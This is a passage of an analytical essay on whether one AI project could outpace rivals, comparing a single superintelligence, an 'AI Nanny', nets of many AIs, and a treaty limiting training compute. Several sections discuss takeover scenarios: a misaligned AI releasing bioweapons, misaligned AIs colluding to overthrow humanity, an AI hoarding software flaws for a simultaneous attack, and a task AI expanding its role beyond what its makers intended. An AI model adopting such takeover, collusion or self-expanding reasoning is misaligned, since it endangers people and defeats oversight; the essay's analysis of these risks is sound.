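If one project were already outgrowing the rest, its models should be pulling ahead, but no company's public models are. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI ability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2 on a different index, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next. A month earlier, another Claude model had shared first place on Epoch's index with the previous version of Astra, and Google was closer to the front than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

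Different models also lead in different subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 on the index's mathematics scale but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software lead probably matters more for a takeoff, since AI research is largely writing and running code.

Models that tie on an overall index can still perform differently on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. The two models in the title are level on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of employees, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard on any task.

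The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matters more for lasting prevention, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a public closed model first reached the same score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, which is longer, in cybersecurity, the skill a leader would need to break into its rivals' computers.

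It is less clear whether the open models are catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they lag closed models by about 4.4 months. It also finds that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. Raschka's figures don't show the gap narrowing in this way. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, only slightly more than Kimi K3.1 Pro was two years later. However, a few individual releases are weak evidence for any trend.

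All these comparisons use public models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that had begun a takeoff would have good reasons to keep its best model private, so small gaps between public models are weak evidence that the gaps between private ones are equally small.

### A three-month lead at different speeds

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

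The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

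The table applies the formula to a lead of three months, about the size of Kimi's lag in December. It uses time horizon as a stand-in for general ability, which favors the formula, because an AI that can finish tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as good at stopping a rival.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead | Lead needed for a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
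| Year | 1.2 times | 10 years |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3 years |
| Month | 8 times | 10 months |
| Week | about 8,000 times | 10 weeks |

At the current rate of progress measured by METR, a three-month lead makes the leader less than twice as capable as the follower. That might win customers, but nobody would expect it to let the leader subdue the rest of the world. The same lead would give a thousandfold advantage only if capability doubled about every nine days.

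Growth could also start at today's pace and accelerate. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Mathematically, ability then becomes infinite after 18 months. The follower stays three months behind throughout, but the leader's relative advantage grows. The leader is 1.8 times as able when the follower starts, about 9 times as able three months before that point, 74 times one month before it, and nearly 2,900 times one week before it.

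No real system grows to infinity, because experiments take time and chips and electricity run short. Suppose these limits halt the leader one month before its growth would have become infinite, when it is 74 times as able as the follower. If the follower keeps to the same path, it reaches the same level three months later. So the leader would have three months to stop every rival. Its first-mover advantage would last longer only if it succeeded, or if its growth had no nearby limit.

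Theft would shorten the window further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company soon trained an AI that surpassed its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. In the example, a rival with a week-old copy would be a week behind instead of three months, and with one month to go the leader would be only twice as able as the rival. The thief would still need enough chips to keep up, but a project that hopes to come first and stay first has to be as good at security as at research.

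### Whether a takeoff has begun

The case for fast growth became stronger in November 2026, when METR published a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI abilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, credited most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little human help.

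Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. That miss is a good reason to take fast growth more seriously, but also to be wary of the new forecast, which comes partly from the same model with new data.

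METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, so the public cannot check it, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers go faster. If so, at least some of the company's lead rests on secrets, as Yudkowsky expected. Hanson would predict that these secrets will leak, but they have not yet.

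Other results suggest that AI is still weak at the parts of research that are hardest to check. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's figures widened between June and October.

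These findings are compatible. AI may be doubling the speed of research by taking over the coding and the experiments while people still choose what to work on. But a constant doubling of speed is not a takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense. It would shorten a doubling time of 7.2 months to 3.6 months, so a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.3. A runaway lead requires the speed-up itself to keep growing as the AIs improve, and one year of acceleration at one company is too little evidence that it will. During that year, people also directed the research, companies sold access to their best models, and staff moved between rivals. Those conditions would no longer hold if a company kept its AI researchers to itself. No benchmark measures whether an AI could find and stop a hidden project trying to evade it.

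### What lasting prevention requires

Building the first superintelligence does not by itself prevent others from being built later. Any agency that wants to rule out unfriendly superintelligence for good has to find dangerous projects, stop them before they can resist, and keep doing so as the projects become easier to hide.

Rival projects are easiest to find when training takes a huge data centre, because outsiders can trace the tens of thousands of specialised chips it needs and can detect that it uses as much electricity as a town. A project that starts from a stolen or downloaded model leaves fewer traces, because someone else has already done the most expensive part of the work. Stopping a project once it is found takes either authority that the project's government accepts or force. It also takes good judgment, since a false alarm might lead to an attack on a hospital's computers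 or on a nuclear-armed state.

The hardest part of stopping all other superintelligences is continuing to do so, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table shows how far the requirement would fall if each of these rates continued.

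| Requirement halves every | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 147 times | 4,100 times | 17 million times |
| 8 months | 23 times | 180 times | 33,000 times |
| 14 months | 6 times | 20 times | 380 times |

Suppose building the first superintelligence took 100,000 chips running for 100 days. At the middle rate, someone could build another in the same time with about 550 chips five years later, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building, and with three chips ten years later. At the slow rate, it would still take about 260 chips after ten years. Better chips would reduce these numbers further.

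The estimate covers language models from 2012 to 2023, so it may be out of date, and none of these rates is likely to hold for ever. Prevention would also change the rate. In those years thousands of people were looking for ways to train models with less computing power and publishing what they found. An agency that restricted this research as well as the training runs would slow the decline in the computing power needed, while AI researchers working in secret would speed it up. Still, an inspectorate that began by watching a few hundred data centres might need more power over daily life within a decade just to keep the danger from growing. It might have to watch ordinary computers, control the supply of chips or police what people study.

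### An AI Nanny, a task AI and a sovereign

How much an AI has to do to meet these requirements affects how hard it is to build safely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) made the best-known proposal for an intermediate design in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny...?* His Nanny would be smarter than people, but not enormously so. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a large force of robots. Its makers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission. It would have to avoid anything that a strong majority of humanity would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

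The Nanny falls between MIRI's two designs, the task AI and the sovereign.

| | Task AI | AI Nanny | Friendly sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it holds power | Until it finishes one job | Up to 200 years | Indefinitely |
| What its makers must specify | The job and the side effects to avoid | A list of duties and limits | Values good enough for the whole future |
| Who deals with later projects | People, or the AI again if they ask it | The Nanny | The sovereign |
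| Whether it is a singleton | Not necessarily | Yes, for a time | Yes |

One clear attraction of Goertzel's design is that its makers only have to decide how to keep the world stable while people think, not what the best possible future is. If they get something slightly wrong, the mistake lasts only until the AI's fixed term ends.

The Nanny is barred from rapidly raising its own intelligence, which makes it less frightening but also makes its job harder. It has to keep everyone else below its level for up to two centuries, while overtaking it becomes easier. A single hidden project that became more intelligent than the Nanny would end its rule.

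Some of the Nanny's instructions also require more than they seem to. To know what a strong majority of humanity would oppose if they understood it, the Nanny would need a good model of human values and of how people change their minds when they learn new facts, which is much the same model a Friendly sovereign needs. Somebody must also still make sure that the more intelligent successor is Friendly before the Nanny hands over control.

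### Strong enough and still safe

A limited AI that is too weak to do much harm is probably also too weak to stop the world's other projects. One strong enough to stop them could do catastrophic harm if its goals were slightly wrong, so its makers may have to solve nearly all of the problem they hoped to postpone. Writers on AI safety sometimes call a task like stopping those projects "FAI-complete", meaning that anyone able to do it safely could also build a Friendly AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that no act is weak enough to be safe by default, strong enough to stop everyone else from building a deadly AGI, and impossible without an AGI, which is why nobody had managed to name one.

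In the familiar example of an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, a small job grows into a much larger one. Governments would regard the team responsible as an enemy, so to survive, the team would need an AI that could hold off their armed forces. To keep the chip factories closed, the team would have to supervise industry in countries that hated it, and govern those countries if their economies began to collapse. To do all this without a disaster, the AI would need to understand war, politics and human welfare about as well as a sovereign.

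Defenders of limited AI have suggested acts that would provoke less resistance. An AI might persuade governments to shut the projects down. But if it could reliably change every government's mind, it would already be ruling the world by propaganda, and its makers would have to trust it with that power. Alternatively, an AI might release tiny machines that do nothing but destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate. People would then presumably design chips that the machines did not recognise as GPUs, so somebody would have to keep updating the machines.

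A better reply distinguishes the AI from the technology it designs. In the plan to upload human researchers, for example, an AI could design the scanning equipment, and people could test it on small pieces of living tissue, then on simple animals, then on more complex ones, before scanning any person. At each step they could compare the upload with the original. The AI could stay switched off while the equipment was in use. It would need to know a lot of neuroscience and engineering but would not have to fight anyone or judge what humanity wants. But an AI good enough at science to invent such equipment might be general enough to be dangerous, and the computers that could run uploads might also allow someone else to build an AGI first.

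A task AI and a sovereign might be equally able to kill everyone, but "scan this brain accurately" is a far simpler goal to specify than "make the future go well". This suggests that a task AI would be easier to align. Alignment methods too crude for a sovereign might be good enough for a brain-scanning AI, but this is a hope about future methods, because current ones are imperfect even for today's models.

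The hope is weaker when the job is long and takes place out in the world. An AI with a large, long-running task would do badly at it if another AI destroyed the world in the meantime, so it would have a reason to prevent that whether or not its makers had asked. Telling it to avoid bad side effects might not keep it from becoming a guardian its makers never intended. If it understood "bad side effects" broadly enough to be safe, it might count leaving the world to an unfriendly AI as one. The dilemma therefore applies most strongly to AIs that must keep the peace themselves, including the Nanny, and least to those that produce a tool, hand it over and stop.

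### How much time a pivotal act would buy

If an AI produces a tool and then stops, people must deal with whatever comes next, and they may not have long. Dai's objection to destroying GPUs, that people would build more, gets stronger as training requires less computing power. Suppose the latest training run had used every chip in the world, an AI then destroyed them all, and industry took four years to replace them at a steady pace. If the computing power needed for that run kept halving every eight months, developers could repeat it after about fourteen months, with less than a third of the chips replaced. The real delay would probably be longer than that, since researchers without chips would improve training efficiency more slowly, but still shorter than the four years needed to replace all the chips.

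Shutting down every rival for good would end the race between projects, but the people in charge might still feel they had to decide quickly what values to give an eventual sovereign. Patients would be dying of diseases that the sovereign could cure, and each faction in the ruling coalition might fear losing influence if it waited. In their hurry, they might adopt a rule that appears to combine everyone's wishes fairly but has an unnoticed flaw. Under this rule, people would live long and happy lives but gradually choose to have fewer descendants, and humanity would die out over a few dozen generations without anyone feeling coerced. One more year of study might have exposed the flaw.

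A short delay can still be valuable if somebody can think quickly enough to use it. In Arbital's example, fifty uploaded researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed. Fourteen months would give each of them more than 11,000 years to work on alignment, provided they stayed sane and no rival had uploads working on AGI.

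## Whether many AIs could hold a dangerous one in check

If no project gets far enough ahead to shut down the others, the world will contain several superintelligences, and some may be unfriendly. Proponents of a Friendly singleton assume that a single unfriendly one would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that many AIs of similar strength, most of them aligned, could police the few that are not.

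### Four ways to make every AI safe

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Alignment is a local solution because even if one laboratory aligns its AI perfectly, another could still build a dangerous one, unless everyone adopts the first laboratory's method or the aligned AI takes control. Turchin and Denkenberger sort global solutions into four classes.

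| Class | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Governments ban the technology or restrict something scarce, such as chip factories | Enforcement needs something close to a world government |
| One AI | The first superintelligence stops anyone from building another | Rival states may attack the project before it succeeds |
| A net of AIs | Many AIs watch and restrain one another | The net may collapse into war or dictatorship |
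| Humans inside AI | People merge with machines or become uploads, so the superintelligence is partly human | A purely artificial part may outgrow the human part |

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a system merging humans with machines would still need police, because a more powerful AI could appear inside it and have no use for the humans.

Together, the members of a net of AIs are far more intelligent than any single rogue, so they should be able to spot and contain it. They also have different goals, so if the makers of one AI get its goals badly wrong, the others still pursue something better. A singleton has no such backup. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the net to the immune system, which keeps any one of the body's 30 trillion cells from multiplying without limit. But immune systems often fail, and cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide. Humanity survives these failures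 because each kills at most one person, whereas a failure of the net could kill everyone.

Turchin and Denkenberger call their net a "Multipolar Singleton" because constant negotiation and trade among its members would coordinate the whole world. If the net could stop any AI from growing too powerful, it might well meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, as his example of a universally enforced moral code does. Someone who trusts such a net can agree that humanity needs a singleton and deny only that it must be a single machine. A looser net, whose members defend themselves and help each other when attacked, would be a real alternative to a singleton.

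Such a net might grow out of open research. If many teams shared their results, none could easily get far ahead, and a team that stopped sharing would arouse suspicion, as German physicists did when they stopped publishing on uranium in 1939. However, openness also helps a rogue project that uses others' results without sharing its own. More teams would mean more policing but also more careless builders, and Turchin and Denkenberger also cite a model by Bostrom and colleagues in which risk rises with the number of competing teams.

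### Law and trade

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks ordinary institutions could do most of the policing. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he predicts that many organisations will supply many AIs, and that the best AI in each field will have several competitors almost as good. He argues that a misaligned AI would mostly harm its makers and customers, so they have good reason to test it. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but rarely threaten the rest of the world.

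Hanson considers a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs seizes human property and most people die. He points out that any group with a temporary majority of force could try this today. For example, working adults could kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because of legal punishment, social disapproval, and the risk that a first seizure might make it easier for someone else to seize their own property later, with altruism mattering less. *Prefer Law to Values* compares a future with vastly superior AIs to a country where one might retire. A sensible retiree would care much more about whether the inhabitants respect property than about their answers to a survey of values.

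Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related case with game theory. They would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. People and AIs could then make small trades over and over, and whichever side attacked would lose the gains from all future trades.

If trade with humanity is worth one unit a year to an AI that discounts the future at 5% a year, all future trade is worth about 20 units to it. The AI then gains from an attack only if it expects to seize more than that after subtracting its losses from the fight. But as AIs learn to do everything people do at lower cost, the value of trading with people falls towards zero, while their land and energy remain valuable. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a similar calculation, although its author had come to find Hanson's view more plausible than it first seemed.

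Once people have little to sell, their safety depends on the AIs' need for law among themselves. Hanson expects AIs to avoid undermining a law that protects them all. But AIs could keep that law for one another and exclude humans from it. European settlers in North America took land from the people who already lived there, yet continued to enforce contracts and property rights among themselves. AIs would also lack a reason that workers have to protect the old, since workers expect to grow old but no AI expects to become human. Hanson's argument would be stronger if it were unclear whom the law protected, for instance if older AIs feared that newer ones would treat them as the older ones had treated people.

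### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls in *d/acc* for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest if attack is easy, but thinks many independent communities can survive side by side if defence is easy. Buterin thinks people can at least shift the balance of power between AIs by deciding what to build first, though Yudkowsky had written that they cannot choose it.

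Buterin (2025) applied this idea in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a misaligned AI that takes over the world and then kills nearly everyone in 2030 with a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the scenario cures ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus detectors.

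Buterin's illustrative figures are a fourfold cut in transmission from cleaner air, a threefold cut from instant testing and a 1.5-fold cut from stronger immunity. Together these reduce the spread of an airborne disease 18-fold. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. For measles, that is true only near the top of the range. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold cut each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others and the disease would keep spreading. An attacker could also design something more contagious. But Buterin's argument does not require a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

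Buterin says his defences depend on three preconditions:

- Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, doubts that these conditions would hold. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that an aligned rival could in principle block any particular attack, but thinks a six-month lead is probably too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he expects that aligning an AI properly would delay a company by more than three months, so the aligned AIs would tend to arrive late. Tom Davidson replied in a comment on the post that a six-month lead seems tolerable when both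 a takeover and the defences against it would take years of physical construction.

If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, the leader is about 3.2 times as able as a follower six months behind, and four such followers could outmatch it if their abilities added up. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as able, so matching it would take 64 such followers, far more than the number of serious developers. Abilities also don't always add up. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move.

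### What the defenders need

For a net of AIs to work, its members must detect attacks early and command more resources than the attackers. Attacks must not require far fewer resources than the defences against them, and the defenders must not all fail or change sides together.

Early detection matters most when a single attack could be final. Turchin and Denkenberger raise the objection to their own proposal that an AI might build an enormous nuclear bomb salted with cobalt, or a deadly virus, and kill everyone before the others could respond. They hope that enough mutual surveillance would prevent this. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep", meaning to strengthen potential victims' defences rather than hunt for attackers. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot put everyone in body armour. Where such defences are impractical, a net of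 AIs would need much the same surveillance as a singleton, though its members could divide the work.

The share of resources that defenders need depends on how hard it is to stop an attack. If it takes *k* units of resources to stop an attack that uses one unit, the defenders must hold at least *k*/(1 + *k*) of all resources. They need half when *k* is 1, 91% when *k* is 10, and 99% when *k* is 100. Knowing that most AIs are aligned is therefore not enough to tell whether the world is safe.

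Even defenders with ample resources are in danger if they share a weakness. Suppose each of *n* defending AIs stops 90% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. If the defenders fail independently, an attack has a 0.1ⁿ chance of success, or one in 1,000 for three defenders. Now suppose 1% of attacks exploit a flaw that all the defenders share, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same data. The table gives the chance that humanity stops 100 attacks in a row.

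| Number of defenders | Failures are independent | 1% of attacks exploit a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 37% |

If defenders fail independently, adding a few more makes it almost certain that they will stop all 100 attacks. But if each attack has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw that every defender shares, the chance of stopping them all can't exceed 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, however many defenders there are. For a 90% chance, each attack's chance of exploiting a shared flaw would have to be about 0.1% or less.

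Assuming that attacks arrive at random favours the defenders. An intelligent attacker would look for flaws the defenders share, and if it had copies of the defending AIs, it could practise on them in private. But the example also favours the attackers by giving them 100 attempts, when in practice a failed attack would warn the defenders, who might repair the flaw and shut the attacker down.

AIs built with current methods seem likely to share flaws. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski points out that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their models in similar ways on similar data. A thousand AIs from a handful of training recipes might provide only a handful of independent defenders. Demski also notes that AIs would create the defensive technology in Buterin's reply. If the best AIs were all misaligned, they could produce poor versions of any defenses that stood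 in their way.

Collusion is more dangerous than a shared blind spot because it disables every defender at once. If there is a 20% chance that all the defenders secretly favour the attacker, humanity's chance of surviving cannot exceed 80%, even if the technical defences are perfect. Lukas Finnveden argues in the same discussion that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter suggests that one of them might do better by helping humanity defeat the others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis answers that people could not enforce such a deal or trust any tool the AI gave them for checking it. So rivalry among AIs protects people only if some of the AIs care about them, or if people keep enough power to be useful allies.

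### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

AIs already help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Buterin expects the defenders to win in the long run. If everyone has an AI that is good at finding flaws, developers can run it on their programs and fix what it finds before any attacker sees the code. But if an attacker gets such an AI first, they will find plenty of flaws to exploit.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards, so the head start lasted only about two months.

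In Project Glasswing, Anthropic strengthened other people's defences by giving them access to its best model, which no leader does in Kokotajlo's scenario. But Anthropic could do this only because people controlled the model. If the most capable AI were the attacker, nobody could make it help the defenders. The programme's existence also does not show how many serious flaws the defenders fixed in time.

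Even if defenders find a software flaw first, attackers may still be able to exploit it. Suppose researchers use an AI to discover a critical flaw in software that most websites run, and the developers publish a fix. Attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, and one attack works against all sites that haven't installed the fix, however independent their operators are. A superintelligence might also find such a flaw before anyone else and keep it secret until it was ready to attack everywhere.

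### Resilience

No defence will stop every attack, so it matters how well society can withstand the ones that succeed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that do not depend on aligning every model or keeping it away from dangerous people. They favour a broad range of defences centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. A hospital is more resilient if it can work from paper records for a week, and a power grid is more resilient if engineers can restart it without the internet.

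In the earlier example, resilience reduces the risk from the defenders' shared flaw, which adding more defenders does not do. With five defenders, if society recovers from nine in ten of the attacks that get past them, the chance of avoiding disaster over 100 attacks rises from 37% to 90%.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence would remove all such bottlenecks. If their argument is right, even a very intelligent AI would need factories, suppliers and permissions before it could do much, and people would have time to notice and react.

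The same bottlenecks slow the defence, though, and a hidden attacker needs fewer permissions than a defender such as a health ministry. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He gave this as an example of defences arriving late even when the technology for them exists.

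The two sides also have different kinds of AI in mind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, and contrasted this view with treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Resilience is a good defense against criminals with powerful tools, and against an AI that causes one accident and stops. It is a weaker defense against a superintelligence that keeps attacking while people try to recover, and it can't help if an attack kills everyone.

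### Losing out through competition

A world of many AIs could also go badly without any AI attacking anyone. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that unrestrained competition might gradually eliminate everything people value while intelligence and technology continued to flourish. Play, art and friendship take time that a competitor could spend on work. He imagined uploads replacing more and more of their minds with efficient standard modules, until they were highly productive but no longer conscious. He thought that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed what competition rewards.

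*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how the process might begin in ordinary economies and states. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AIs replace most workers, people lose their wages and much of their bargaining power. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens.

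Competition makes it hard for firms to keep people in charge of important decisions. Suppose firms that do so start with 90% of the economy, and firms that leave everything to AI grow 10% a year faster. The firms with people in charge lose their majority after about 23 years and hold 7% after 50. If the difference is 2% a year, they keep their majority for about 111 years. This shift can happen even if no individual AI is misaligned and each does exactly what its owner asks.

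Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but no longer control the economy's direction, from absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. Hanson also expects AIs' share of wealth to grow, but he thinks people who own enough assets could still live well, and he proposes insurance that would pay out if machines suddenly took most jobs. They disagree largely about whether people can keep their property once nobody needs their work, taxes or support.

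All this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped before AIs could do most jobs, employers and governments would still depend on people. But anyone who worries about superintelligence already expects progress to go much further than that, so they have little reason to find this possibility reassuring.

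Gradual erosion would leave more time to respond than a sudden attack, and the response would not have to be a Friendly AI. Governments could tax AI companies and distribute the income, or require that humans make certain decisions. But a country that did so alone might fall behind its competitors. The net of AIs has the same problem in policing its members. An AI that spends part of its income watching for rogues grows more slowly than one that leaves the job to others, so the AIs that do the policing gradually lose their share of the resources they need for it. A levy on every AI would remove the advantage of leaving the job to others, but somebody would have to be strong enough to collect it from the largest AIs.

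## Whether governments could prevent it without a superintelligence

The case for a Friendly singleton assumes that human institutions cannot prevent an unfriendly superintelligence indefinitely. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute addressed this point in one sentence, replying to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had suggested restricting technologies like AI worldwide. They thought a treaty would be hard to enforce but did not examine how one might work.

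### From Friendly AI to a global ban

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky was calling for such a treaty himself. He and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Bostrom reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has helped the world prepare.

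Yudkowsky's view of the alternative to a ban changed in those fifteen years, though treaties did not become easier to enforce. In 2001 he warned against choosing a plan that ends in disaster 85.5% of the time over one with a definite 20% risk. He now puts the risk of going ahead above 95%. Someone who believes that should prefer the plan with the 85.5% risk, so a ban that will probably fail is still worth trying if nothing else has a better chance.

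### What a ban would limit

Researchers at MIRI have drafted the text of a possible ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would form its first Executive Council, and a technical body under them would coordinate inspections.

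The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers hand over code and data, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

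The upper limit is below what some developers had already used. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The draft also limits chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even at full speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters at different sites could do it in a week if they could work together efficiently over the internet. For this reason the draft forbids research into training methods that spread the work over many sites.

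It also forbids research into more efficient training in general, which is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, close to Ho and colleagues' finding that it halves every eight months. The table shows how long it would take for an unmonitored run of 10²² operations to match what 10²⁴ operations achieve when the ban begins.

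| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until an unmonitored run matches the old limit |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 years |
| 2 times | 7 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 1.2 times | 25 years |
| 1.1 times | 48 years |

The technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. So a ban on large training runs could last a few years by itself, but one meant to last decades would also require slowing research almost to a halt.

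Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

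### How inspectors would check compliance

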